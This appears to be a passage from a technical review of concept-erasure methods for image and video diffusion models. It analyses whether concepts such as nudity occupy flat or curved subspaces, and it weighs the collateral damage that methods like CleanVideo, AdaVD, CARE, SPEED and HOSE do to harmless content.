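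On FLUX.1-dev, where the method edits embedding layers, it reduced nudity less. The nudity rate fell from 44% to 23% on I2P prompts and from 93% to 43% on the adversarial set. With UCE, the rates were 30% and 56%. Neither a rank-one formula nor a subspace-based rotation came close to removing nudity from the newer model, whereas Double Projections removed objects almost completely.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that working with subspaces has drawbacks. The SVD could become computationally demanding in larger models, and relational or compositional concepts need further work. The edited model may also draw something intermediate instead of the chosen anchor, because the objective specifies which subspace the target should move into but not where in it the target should end up. They say this could limit the method's use for editing, where the replacement has to be exact.

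## Are concept regions flat or curved?

Projection removes flat shapes such as lines and planes, but a concept's representations may lie along a curve. If they do, a single direction can describe the concept well for a narrow range of prompts but poorly for a wide one.

### One dimension nearby, two overall

Suppose that one number, θ, controls a concept and that changing θ moves the representation around the circle (cos θ, sin θ). The circle has one intrinsic dimension but spans two linear ones. The direction in which the representation moves as θ increases is the tangent:

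d/dθ (cos θ, sin θ) = (−sin θ, cos θ)

At θ = 0, the tangent is (0, 1). A quarter of the way round the circle, it is (−1, 0), perpendicular to the first tangent. Halfway round, it is (0, −1), so adding (0, 1) there would move the representation backwards.

The number of dimensions that an SVD finds depends on how much of the circle the data cover. If we spread points evenly along an arc and centre them, the first singular direction accounts for this share of their variance:

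| Arc | Share along the first direction |
|---|---|
| 20° | 99.8% |
| 90° | 96% |
| 180° | 84% |
| 360° | 50% |

With a threshold of 95%, a quarter circle counts as one-dimensional and a half circle as two-dimensional. Other curves span more dimensions. A single number, t, specifies any point on the curve (t, t², t³, t⁴), but the curve spans four dimensions. Projection can remove curves like these, but it may have to remove many directions.

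### Tangents in the bottleneck

In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Park, Kwon and colleagues looked for tangents in U-Net models by computing the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the bottleneck activation h with respect to the noisy image x. A small change v in x changes h by about Jv, and the SVD of J orders changes in x by how strongly h responds to them. For the circle, J would be the single column (−sin θ, cos θ), which has rank one everywhere but changes direction with θ. The rank of J therefore gives the local dimension, and comparing the directions of J at different points helps test whether the region is flat.

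Park and colleagues kept only the leading directions at each point (they give 50 as an example) and treated the space they span in h as the local tangent space. They then measured the angles between tangent spaces, with t = T as the noisiest step:

- Across 15 images, the tangent spaces were most alike at t = T and grew apart as the pictures took shape. A direction found for one image also edited other images at T, but it worked poorly at 0.6T.
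- The directions at T changed broad features such as age or species, while those at 0.6T changed details such as facial expression. The tangent spaces varied less from step to step in a model trained on aligned faces than in one trained on the more varied pictures in ImageNet.
- In Stable Diffusion, similar captions produced similar tangent spaces, especially early in denoising. Below about 0.7T, even different captions led to increasingly similar tangent spaces, which suggests that the prompt had less influence by then.

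The 50 directions cover anything that could change in an image, so their number doesn't estimate the dimension of a single concept. The differences between tangent spaces also don't prove that h-space is curved. If h could move in 200 directions within a flat subspace, the 50 in which it moves most could still vary from image to image. Park and colleagues assumed h-space is flat based on Kwon and colleagues' earlier edits, and did not measure its curvature.

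The failed transfers at 0.6T still suggest that a single activation direction may not work throughout denoising. Kwon and colleagues could average their vector for smiling over the steps with little change in the results, but they applied it only during early denoising, when different images have the most similar tangent spaces. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, cross-attention directions from a one-step run erased a concept much less effectively than directions from ten steps. Erasers that work on the text embedding avoid this problem because the embedding is the same at every step.

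### How linear is the predicted image?

*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Jacobian of the model's estimate of the clean image instead of that of the bottleneck. Its editing method, LOCO Edit, changes the noisy image once, along a singular vector of this Jacobian, and then lets denoising continue.

They measured the Jacobian's rank in four models, including both U-Nets and transformers. On a scale where t = 0 is a clean image and t = 1 is pure noise, the rank was less than a tenth of the number of image dimensions for t between 0.2 and 0.7, and close to the full number at both ends. One of the models generates CIFAR-10 images, which have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so "low rank" there could still mean up to 307 local directions. These too describe everything that can vary in the image.

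To test for local linearity, they compared the model's actual prediction f after a step of length λ with the prediction from the Jacobian:

f(x + λv) ≈ f(x) + λJv

At t = 0.7, the two sides had nearly the same length and direction even for λ = 40. But both sides include the original prediction f(x), which can hide a large error in the change. For example, suppose f(x) = (10, 0, 0), the Jacobian predicts a change of (0, 1, 0), and the actual change is (0, 0, 1). The two sides are then (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), which have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the changes are perpendicular. Subtracting f(x) from both sides before comparing them would make the test much stricter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also show edits that grow steadily with the size of the step, which is more direct evidence of linearity.

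The LOCO Edit paper reports that its directions transfer between images and between noise levels. This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' results, but the two groups took derivatives of different outputs, and transfer is probably easier among similar images such as aligned faces. The theory behind LOCO Edit also allows for regions that are flat locally but not globally. It models the images as a mixture of low-rank Gaussian distributions, each of which can lie in its own subspace, so a direction that works in one subspace may not exist in another.

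Later work focuses on how to measure distance. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines distance differently for deterministic and stochastic samplers. A deterministic sampler produces one image from each starting noise, so the distance between two noises can be measured by comparing their images. With a stochastic sampler, each noise leads to a distribution of possible images, and the distance is measured between those distributions. Straight-line edits often work poorly on real data, so *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) derives a distance measure for noisy images from a trained model, without further training.

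These distances can identify better paths for editing, but we can't use them to determine how many directions to project out. A circle, for example, spans a plane, but measuring distances along it would reveal no curvature, since any short piece of it has the same distances as a piece of a line.

### Curves in SDXL and FLUX.1

Butt and colleagues tested for bending more directly by prompting FLUX.1 for intermediate states. For each of ten concepts, they wrote prompts for five ordered levels, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated images from the same starting noise. They measured what one transformer block added to the image vectors and compared the intermediate levels with the direction from the first level to the last.

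Butt and colleagues scored each level's displacement from the first level on a scale from 0 (exactly along that direction) to 1 (perpendicular to it). Every intermediate level scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7. They interpret a score of 0.7 as meaning that at most 30% of the displacement follows the line. That is right if the score is a ratio of squared lengths, but they call it a residual norm, which suggests a ratio of ordinary lengths. In that case, the part along the line would be 71% as long as the whole displacement (√(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71). The intermediate levels are well off the line on either reading.

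Points off a line do not have to form a curve, since "wavy" and "curly" could each have a separate direction. Butt and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve, with a single number giving the position along it, and tested it on new images. The table gives the share of the changes between levels that each fit failed to explain:

| Model | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 62% | 47% |
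| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 49% | 45% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 54% | 48% |

The curve fits better in all three cases, but it still leaves almost half the changes unexplained. The curve came from the one-step activations, which may be why its advantage is smaller in the other two rows. A curve fitted to only the first three levels of hair curliness could produce the last two, which suggests a continuous path rather than five unrelated directions.

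How much the path bent depended on the concept and the range. Age followed a fairly straight path. Over the full range of hair curliness, a straight line missed 25% of the fitted curve's variation, compared with 14% for facial expression. These shares shrank over shorter ranges, as in the table of arcs.

Some of the curve's reported advantage may come from a poor choice of line. For hair curliness, the changes predicted by the curve had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the actual changes, compared with 0.20 for the straight direction. If a line can capture 75% of the curve's variation, the best line should score much higher than 0.20.

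For SDXL, the evidence comes from *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which trains a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary vectors are grouped into blocks. Each block spans a small subspace, so it can represent a concept with several dimensions. Within the blocks for concepts such as hats and coffee, the activations traced a curved surface instead of filling a flat plane. Moving between points on that surface changed the kind of hat or coffee in the picture while keeping the image sensible. The surface's axes had no separate meanings, which suggests that the block does not just combine two unrelated concepts.

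None of these experiments covers nudity, an artist's style or a named person. Age and curliness have a natural order, so they were already good candidates for a curve.

### An eraser for video with a gate

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, provide recent evidence on nudity from text-to-video models. Their method leaves the original weights alone and changes the vector h at each position in the video:

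h' = h + Rᵀ[g ⊙ (Ah + b − Rh)]

The rows of the matrix R are K perpendicular unit vectors, so Rh gives the coordinates of h in the K-dimensional subspace they span. Training fits A and b so that Ah + b gives the coordinates of a harmless substitute, such as a clothed person. The gate g contains a number for each of the K coordinates that sets how far it moves toward the substitute's, from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way), and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

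Each gate value is the product of three factors. The first depends on both the prompt and the content at that position, the second on the denoising step, and the third on the prompt alone. This lets the method limit its intervention to the parts of a frame that show the concept, starting when they begin to show it.

Liao and colleagues motivate the small subspace with a theorem, but it applies only to a linear approximation of the network around each sampled state. An error term covers the effects of nonlinearity, and Liao and colleagues say its size must be measured for each concept and model. The theorem therefore can't show that the concept is flat over a wide range.

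Its bound on the dimension is also too loose to help. For L layers, each with H attention heads of size d_h, the bound is 2·H·d_h·L. The paper calculates a bound of 2,048 for one layer with 16 heads of size 64, and calls this small compared with a hidden dimension of over 10,000. But a transformer's heads normally divide the layer's width between them, so a layer with 16 heads of size 64 would have vectors of 1,024 entries. Those vectors can't span more than 1,024 dimensions, so a limit of 2,048 rules nothing out. The bound becomes even looser with more layers.

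The sweep over K is more informative. On CogVideoX-2B, where 20.3% of the unedited model's videos contained nudity, the results were:

| K | Nudity rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 1.7% |
| 5 to 9 | between 1.9% and 3.6% |

This sweep has a clear trend, unlike those for SPM and SuPLoRA. With one direction, two thirds of the nudity remained, and the rate kept falling up to K = 4. The values from K = 5 to K = 9 vary by almost two percentage points with no pattern, so the difference between three directions and four may be partly noise.

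These results do not show that nudity has three or four dimensions. R is fixed rather than learned, so its directions may fit the concept poorly, and several poor directions could have the same effect as one good one. The method also acts in more than one transformer block. Liao and colleagues then used two kinds of search to find inputs that would restore nudity in the version with K = 4. The searches still produced it in 22% and 28% of videos, compared with 47% and 61% for the unedited model.

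They tested the parts of the method on HunyuanVideo, using K = 12:

| Version | Nudity rate |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 26.8% |
| Full method | 7.5% |
| No gate | 14.2% |
| No diversity loss | 11.5% |
| No factor for position | 9.8% |
| No factor for denoising step | 8.4% |
| No factor for the prompt alone | 7.8% |

Without the gate, the method applies the same rule at every position and step, and the nudity rate nearly doubles. Disabling any one of the three factors has a smaller effect. Liao and colleagues disabled a factor by fixing it at 0.5, which also limits the gate to half strength, so some of the increase in those rows may come from a weaker intervention. The position factor still receives the prompt, so the last row does not test a gate without access to the text.

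The diversity loss penalises differences in how far the K gates open on average, so without it the method may rely on only a few of its 12 coordinates. Liao and colleagues say instead that the basis vectors collapse to similar directions without the loss, but these vectors are the rows of R, which are fixed and perpendicular, so they can't collapse. The rise to 11.5% is therefore evidence that using more coordinates helps, which agrees with the sweep on CogVideoX-2B, but it isn't evidence about the angles between basis vectors.

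### Varying strength or a turning direction?

The gate can help even without curvature. Suppose nudity has one fixed direction in HunyuanVideo but is strong only in certain parts of a frame and late in denoising. A gate would still help by intervening only at those positions and steps. Liao and colleagues' measurements fit this possibility, since on harmful prompts the factor for position rose gradually as the concept appeared, and the factor for the denoising step rose sharply towards the end.

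The gate can also change the direction of an edit, because each coordinate has its own gate value. If the gate opens for one coordinate in one place and for a different coordinate elsewhere, the edits in those places point in different directions. Comparing the full method with the version without the gate can't separate the effect of changing the edit's direction from the effect of changing its strength.

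With a single direction (K = 1), the gate can change only that direction's strength, so the sweep on CogVideoX-2B is a better test of whether one fixed direction is enough. In that sweep, one gated direction did much worse than four. This is evidence against a single fixed direction, but it isn't decisive because the direction was not chosen to fit the concept.

We could separate the two explanations by removing differences in strength. For each position, denoising step and prompt, we would subtract the activation for a neutral prompt from the activation for the matching concept prompt, using the same noisy image for both, and scale the difference to length one. If only the strength varies, differences such as (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) all become (1, 0), and the first singular direction accounts for all of the squared length. If the direction turns by 30° at a time, the scaled vectors are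 (1, 0), (0.87, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.87), and the first singular direction accounts for only 83%.

Separate modes would also lower that share. Along a curve, however, the direction turns gradually, so vectors from neighbouring steps or levels should be very similar, and the similarity should fall as they get further apart. Separate modes would instead produce clusters of directions with gaps between them.

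Noise can make a concept's direction appear to turn. Where the concept is weak, the difference vector is mostly noise, and scaling it to length one gives that noise as much influence as a strong signal. Averaging over many starting seeds would reduce the problem, and comparing the averages from two halves of the seeds would show how much apparent turning to expect from noise alone.

FLUX.1 needs another precaution if the vectors are not scaled, because an ordinary SVD could describe almost nothing but a few positions with very long vectors. Butt and colleagues found that the longest vector in an image was 120 to 160 times the median length. They estimate that a handful of such positions could contribute about 99% of the total squared length, although removing them left the pictures unchanged.

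Curvature also matters more for large edits than for small ones. On a circle of radius r, a step of length s along the tangent ends at a distance of √(r² + s²) − r from the circle, which grows with both step length and curvature. For a step of length 1, the distance is 0.05 if the radius is 10 and 0.41 if the radius is 1. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that straight steering fell further behind a curved alternative as curvature increased on artificial surfaces in 512 dimensions. The paper also measures how far an edited point lies from the tangent space of its nearest neighbours, and one could apply this test to a diffusion model's activations.

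Even if the direction turns, this may not matter for erasure. One could check by training and comparing two versions of CleanVideo, one with a single learned direction and a gate that controls only its strength, and one with a separate learned direction for each denoising step. If the per-step version matches the full method, an eraser can still remove one direction at a time, as long as it changes the direction between steps. If it doesn't match, the direction probably also depends on the picture or the prompt, and the eraser would have to adapt to them or remove a larger subspace.

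## How much benign content lies in an unsafe direction?

A direction for nudity will usually contain some harmless content, because pictures with and without nudity differ in other ways. A nude figure shows more skin, its outline follows the body instead of the clothes, and its pose may differ. If most nude figures in the training data were women, the prompt "a nude person" may also make the model more likely to draw a woman than "a person" does. All these changes contribute to the difference between the two prompts' representations.

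Careful prompt wording removes some of the benign content from an unsafe direction. *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (Facchiano, Saravalle et al., 2025) estimates a nudity direction for text-to-video models from five pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair differing by a single adjective. Three pairs describe a woman and two describe a man, so no pair compares a woman with a man. But the adjective still changes how much skin the video shows, and Facchiano and colleagues warn that such a direction may partly overlap with those for "woman" and "man".

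### What an overlap costs

Let u be the removed direction and b a vector for something benign, such as bare shoulders, both of length one. If their cosine similarity is c, projecting out u gives

b' = b − cu, which has length √(1 − c²)

With c = 0.5, b keeps √0.75 ≈ 0.87 of its length. With c = 0.1 it keeps 0.995, and with c = 0.9 only 0.44. If we project out k perpendicular directions, the remaining length is

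√(1 − c₁² − c₂² − … − c_k²)

None of the squares can be negative, so each added direction either shortens b further or leaves its length unchanged. Three directions that each have a cosine of 0.5 with b halve its length, and four reduce it to zero.

The same formula applies to the difference between two benign vectors. Suppose the vectors for a swimsuit and a coat differ mainly in how much skin they imply, so their difference has a cosine of 0.9 with u. Projecting out u shrinks the distance between them to 44% of its original value. The model might then confuse the two garments, even if each vector keeps most of its length.

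### Side effects on harmless prompts

Wei and colleagues erased nudity and violence together from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts, then generated images from ordinary captions in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The last three columns of the table are for the COCO captions, and LPIPS measures how far the images moved from the unedited model's:

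| Version | Body parts detected | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 560 | 26.4 | – | 32.6 |
| UCE | 159 | 24.0 | 0.61 | 38.6 |
| RECE | 98 | 24.9 | 0.58 | 40.4 |
| HOSE | 116 | 26.1 | 0.40 | 34.9 |

These counts use a detector threshold of 0.7. At 0.8, the three edited models have 45 or 46 detections each, yet UCE and RECE changed the harmless images much more than HOSE did. So at least part of the damage depends on how a method edits the model, not only on how much nudity it removes. But the captions cover every kind of scene, so these averages could hide damage to pictures of swimwear or sleeveless clothes.

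Facchiano and colleagues adapted UCE to ZeroScopeT2V, a text-to-video model, and set it to preserve 13 words closely related to nudity, including "woman", "man", "face" and "body". UCE reduced the rate of sexual content from 51.5% to 8.9%, but it raised the Fréchet video distance (FVD), the video counterpart of FID, from 61 to 103. Their own method reached almost the same rate, 9.1%, with an FVD of 64.

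Preserving more words did not help UCE. With 60 preserved words instead of 13, its FVD rose to 487. With 13 words, multiplying the preservation weight by five raised FVD to 308, and halving the weight raised FVD to 463. If overlap with the preserved words were the only problem, a higher weight should have reduced the damage. The adapted edit, which changes the text encoder instead of the cross-attention layers, probably also disturbed the model in other ways.

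Another experiment in the same paper removed directions from Open-Sora, a video model. On prompts for sexual content, removing one direction lowered the rate of unsafe output from 63% to 26%, and removing directions for all five unsafe categories studied, including gore and trademarks, lowered it to 16%. For trademarks, the rate was 41% with one direction removed and 8% with five. Either the directions for different categories overlap or the additional edits weakened the videos in general. The edits did cause some general damage, since the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD, where higher is worse) for prompts about dangerous actions rose from 221 before editing to 273 with one direction removed and 579 with five.

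Erasing a concept can damage others that don't obviously resemble it. When Wei and colleagues erased the tench, a freshwater fish, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detection rates for churches and cassette players each fell by 11 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the edit suppressed correlated features such as repetitive textures. But most of the percentages in this experiment are multiples of 1/36, which suggests 36 images per class, so an 11-point drop may be only four images.

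### Erasing in value space

AdaVD limits damage by deciding separately for each token how much to remove. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, take the embedding of the last token in the concept's name and compute its value vector, t, in each cross-attention layer. During generation, they change the value v of every prompt token except the start marker to

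v' = v − δ · [(t·v)/(t·t)] · t

With δ = 1, this is ordinary projection. But δ is a gate that depends on how similar the two vectors are:

δ = s / (1 + exp(−p[cos(t, v) − ε]))

Here ε is a similarity threshold, p sets how sharply the gate opens around it, and s is the maximum strength. For example, with s = 1, p = 20 and ε = 0.5, a token value with a cosine of 0.7 to the target loses 98% of its component along t, while one with a cosine of 0.3 loses 2%. A benign unit vector with a cosine of 0.5 loses half its component and keeps 0.90 of its length, compared with 0.87 if the whole component were removed.

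On Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing Snoopy lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts from 28.5 to 20.3 with AdaVD and to 20.8 with MACE. Wang and colleagues measured how much each edit damaged five other subjects by calculating the FID between images generated before and after it. The FID was between 2.3 and 8.6 with AdaVD and between 43 and 118 with MACE. Under AdaVD, pictures of dogs changed least, although Snoopy is a dog, and pictures of legislators changed slightly more than pictures of Mickey Mouse. FID also depends on how varied a set of images is, so small differences between subjects may not reflect how much they overlap with Snoopy.

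The gate protects prompts that have little in common with the target, but it can't separate the target from benign content within one token's value. A fully open gate removes everything along t, including anything that Snoopy shares with other cartoon characters. AdaVD may also do little damage partly because it removes little. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, learned tokens recovered the erased concepts about as often after AdaVD as before.

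### Correcting the direction

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, keep AdaVD's gate but replace t with a direction that gives less weight to shared content. Their method, CARE, collects the value vectors of M harmless "anchor" concepts as the rows of a matrix B and computes

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where γ is a positive number that sets the trade-off between erasure and preservation. The update then removes the component of v along d instead of t. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks t most along the directions in which the anchors are large. As γ grows, d approaches the direction of t and CARE becomes AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, d approaches the part of t perpendicular to all the anchors, so the edit leaves any vector in the anchors' span unchanged.

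Suppose that the first entry of a value vector represents what cartoon characters share and the second represents what is specific to Snoopy. Let t = (0.6, 0.8), and let every anchor be (1, 0). Then d = (0.6/(1 + γ), 0.8/γ). With the gate fully open, the anchor and the target keep these shares of their length:

| γ | Anchor keeps | Target keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (AdaVD) | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
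| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Near zero | 1.00 | 0.60 |

What remains of the target is mostly shared content, so Snoopy can still be erased when that remainder is kept. Correcting the direction can even improve erasure. For example, if a prompt asks for Snoopy in an unusual style, the token's value might be (0, 0.8), with none of the shared content. Projecting out t leaves (−0.38, 0.29), which has 36% of the content specific to Snoopy, while projecting out d with γ = 0.5 leaves (−0.19, 0.05), which has only 6%.

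Upman and colleagues also found improvements in both respects on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In this table, the FID is averaged over the four or five concepts they wanted to preserve:

| Erased concept | CLIP score, unedited | AdaVD | CARE | FID for others, AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.5 | 20.3 | 19.4 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Van Gogh's style | 29.2 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Picasso's style | 29.1 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
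| Bruce Lee | 30.8 | 20.7 | 18.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Melania Trump | 29.8 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

The correction helped less when Snoopy and Mickey Mouse were erased together. The CLIP score for Mickey was 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with AdaVD, compared with 26.6 before editing. When CARE erased only Snoopy, the CLIP score for SpongeBob fell from 27.3 to 22.7, even though the FID suggests that pictures of SpongeBob hardly changed. The score was 27.2 when CARE erased Mickey as well, so the 22.7 may be an error.

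Upman and colleagues varied γ with six anchors, erasing Bruce Lee while checking Tom Cruise and erasing Melania Trump while checking Anne Hathaway:

| γ | Lee, CLIP score | Cruise, FID | Trump, CLIP score | Hathaway, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30.0 | 4.1 | 29.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 29.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 17.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 7.6 | 21.2 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 5.3 |
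| AdaVD | 19.0 | 11.7 | 22.3 | 6.9 |

When γ is 0.1 or lower, the erasure fails almost completely. Upman and colleagues attribute this to protecting too much. If so, the model can still produce a likeness using the content in the anchors' span. But d changes smoothly with γ, so geometry alone does not easily explain why erasure fails so abruptly, and at the same value of γ for both people.

The number of anchors had little effect. For Bruce Lee, the CLIP score was 18.0 with two anchors and between 16.4 and 17.3 with four to ten, and the FID stayed between 5.7 and 6.5. Two anchors can protect at most two dimensions, so most of the harmful overlap seems to lie in very few directions. One of these is probably close to the anchors' average, because the formula does not centre the anchors before calculating BᵀB. CARE may therefore work mainly by reducing the weight of content common to many prompts,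 much as subtracting a neutral prompt would.

The choice of anchors mattered more. Anchors closely related to Bruce Lee raised his CLIP score to 22.9 and Tom Cruise's FID to 10.0, so Lee was erased less thoroughly and Cruise was preserved less well than with the standard anchors. We would expect this if some of what makes Lee recognisable lies in directions that similar people share.

### A refusal vector for video

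Facchiano and colleagues apply a similar correction to a direction from contrastive pairs. They average the five activation differences to get a "refusal vector", r. They also collect activations from about 1,000 neutral prompts. With C_r as the covariance matrix of the differences and C_e as that of the neutral activations, they take the leading k singular directions of

C_r − αC_e

as the columns of U_k, and use them to refine r and edit the activation x:

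r* = U_kU_kᵀr

x' = x − λ · [(x·r*)/(r*·r*)] · r*

α sets how strongly a direction is penalized for neutral variation, and λ, set to 1, is the strength of the edit. The edit removes only one direction whatever the value of k. A larger k only means that more of r remains after the refinement. The edit is then built into the model's weights, so it adds no computation during generation.

The refinement is meant to discard parts of r that harmless prompts share, but the formula may not do this reliably. Calculating C_r centres the differences, which subtracts r itself. In the earlier centring example, this left only a direction perpendicular to the average difference, so with k = 1 and no neutral prompts, r* would be zero.

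SVD can also favour neutral content, because it ranks directions by absolute value. Suppose the differences have variances of 4 and 1 along two axes, and neutral prompts have variances of 0 and 6. With α = 1, the subtraction gives 4 and −5. Ranking by signed value would put the second axis last, but SVD ranks it first, even though neutral prompts vary most along it.

Facchiano and colleagues tested the method on Open-Sora, a diffusion transformer with 19 double and 38 single blocks, the same numbers as in FLUX.1:

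| Version | Sexual content |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 44.7% |
| Refusal vector r | 18.0% |
| Refined with PCA | 16.9% |
| Refined with neutral prompts | 13.4% |

A single direction from five pairs removed more than half the sexual content in a recent architecture. The benefit of ordinary PCA may be noise, since drawing a new set of neutral prompts changed the rate by up to 1.8 percentage points on a subset of the prompts, but the benefit of using neutral prompts is larger. This comparison covers only erasure, so it doesn't show whether the refinement protected harmless videos better than the original r.

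Erasure worked best with k = 100 and less well with smaller and larger values. This value doesn't estimate nudity's dimension, because five differences span at most four dimensions after centring, so most of those 100 directions can't come from variation between the pairs. The poor results with small k might instead come from the centring step, which can then remove most of r.

### Editing away from harmless prompts

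Instead of correcting the target direction, an eraser can restrict its edits to directions that harmless prompts do not use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, collect the embeddings of concepts to preserve as the columns of a matrix C₀. They then find every direction perpendicular to all of them, which together form the null space. With P as the projection onto that space, they replace a weight matrix W with W + ΔP. Because PC₀ = 0,

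(W + ΔP)C₀ = WC₀

so the edit leaves the outputs for the preserved concepts exactly the same. The space available for editing has 768 − rank(C₀) dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it shrinks as the set of preserved concepts grows.

With 700 linearly independent embeddings to preserve, for example, 68 dimensions are left. A randomly oriented target embedding c would have only about 9% of its squared length in them, or 30% of its length. To change the target's output by a vector s using only that part, the smallest edit is

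ΔP = s(Pc)ᵀ / ‖Pc‖²

This has the same form as the edit in Double Projections. If ‖Pc‖ is 0.3, an unprotected unit embedding with a cosine of 0.5 to Pc changes by 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.7 times s. If the whole unit-length target lay in the null space, the embedding would change by only 0.5 times s. Protecting more concepts can therefore make the edit more damaging to unprotected content. SPEED limits this damage by penalising large edits, but this can make erasure of the target less complete.

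Li and colleagues describe a related problem in an earlier null-space method. As the preserved set approaches full rank, the exact null space becomes too small to use, so the method also has to edit along directions with small but nonzero singular values. These edits change the preserved concepts, and Li and colleagues found that the concepts degraded more as the set grew.

Their remedy is to protect fewer concepts. They calculate an edit that considers only erasure, measure how much it would change each harmless concept's output, and stop protecting the concepts it would change less than average. This is a practical test of overlap, since a concept that the edit barely changes has little to do with the direction the edit uses. They also protect small variations of the remaining concepts and require the start marker's output to stay fixed.

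HOSE uses an approximate null space from the outset. Wei and colleagues compute the eigenvalues of C₀C₀ᵀ, which are the squared singular values of C₀, and allow edits along directions whose eigenvalues are below a chosen fraction of the largest. The threshold is 5% for shallow layers, 6% for middle layers and 20% for deep layers. C₀ is not centred, so the largest eigenvalue may mainly reflect content that all captions share. If it is much larger than the rest, a 20% threshold could protect very few directions.

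Their comparison of thresholds is the most direct measurement of how erasure and damage change with the size of the subspace. The last three columns again use COCO captions:

| Threshold | Body parts detected | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 560 | 26.4 | – | 32.6 |
| 5% in all layers | 178 | 26.2 | 0.35 | 31.3 |
| HOSE | 116 | 26.1 | 0.40 | 34.9 |
| 20% in all layers | 54 | 25.3 | 0.46 | 40.3 |

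A larger editable space reduced nudity further but also changed harmless images more. The editable space is where the edit may act, not the subspace that nudity occupies. Wei and colleagues also report results for HOSE without its layer-specific thresholds and without both thresholds and projection, but those figures exactly match their figures for SPEED and UCE. The comparison is therefore between whole methods and can't isolate the effect of either component.

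SPEED left 109 detections in these tests, close to HOSE's 116, but its FID of 37.8 was higher than HOSE's 34.9. On one set of adversarial prompts, the unedited model's images had 231 detections, SPEED's had 42 and HOSE's had 19. HOSE therefore did less damage as measured by FID and resisted those prompts better, so the trade-off between erasure and preservation varies by method.

### Is the overlap in the model or in the prompts?

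Even perfect prompts will produce a nudity direction with some benign content if the model's concepts themselves overlap. If the overlap comes from unbalanced prompts, better-matched prompts should remove it.

CARE's results suggest that much of the overlap in AdaVD's direction is avoidable. AdaVD uses the value of a name without subtracting anything, so its direction inevitably includes shared content. Adding a few anchors reduced the damage without weakening most single-concept erasures. But Upman and colleagues tested characters, styles and celebrities, not nudity, which may be harder to separate from ordinary pictures of people.

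The evidence on prompt pairs is weaker. Facchiano and colleagues grouped pairs by how similar their two prompts were. The rate of sexual content was 23.4% with the most similar pairs and about 25% with the others, so closer matching made little difference to erasure. They did not measure how matching affected harmless videos, where we would expect unbalanced pairs to do the most harm.

The right explanation probably depends on the attribute. Both prompts in a pair can specify the same sex, pose and setting, so differences in those attributes should mostly cancel. The difference in visible skin remains, because a nude figure by definition shows more of it than a clothed one. Some of Cai and colleagues' prototypes for sexual content represented lingerie and swimwear, which suggests that the overlap extends to pictures without nudity.

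One could test this by estimating directions for bare arms, body shape, sex and pose from pictures of clothed people only, and measuring their cosines with nudity directions from increasingly well-matched pairs. The cosines for sex and pose should approach zero if the prompts caused the overlap. If the cosine for bare arms levels off well above zero, that overlap is probably part of how the model represents nudity. Suppressing only the part of the nudity direction that isn't shared with bare arms would then show whether the model can stop drawing nudity and still draw people in short sleeves.
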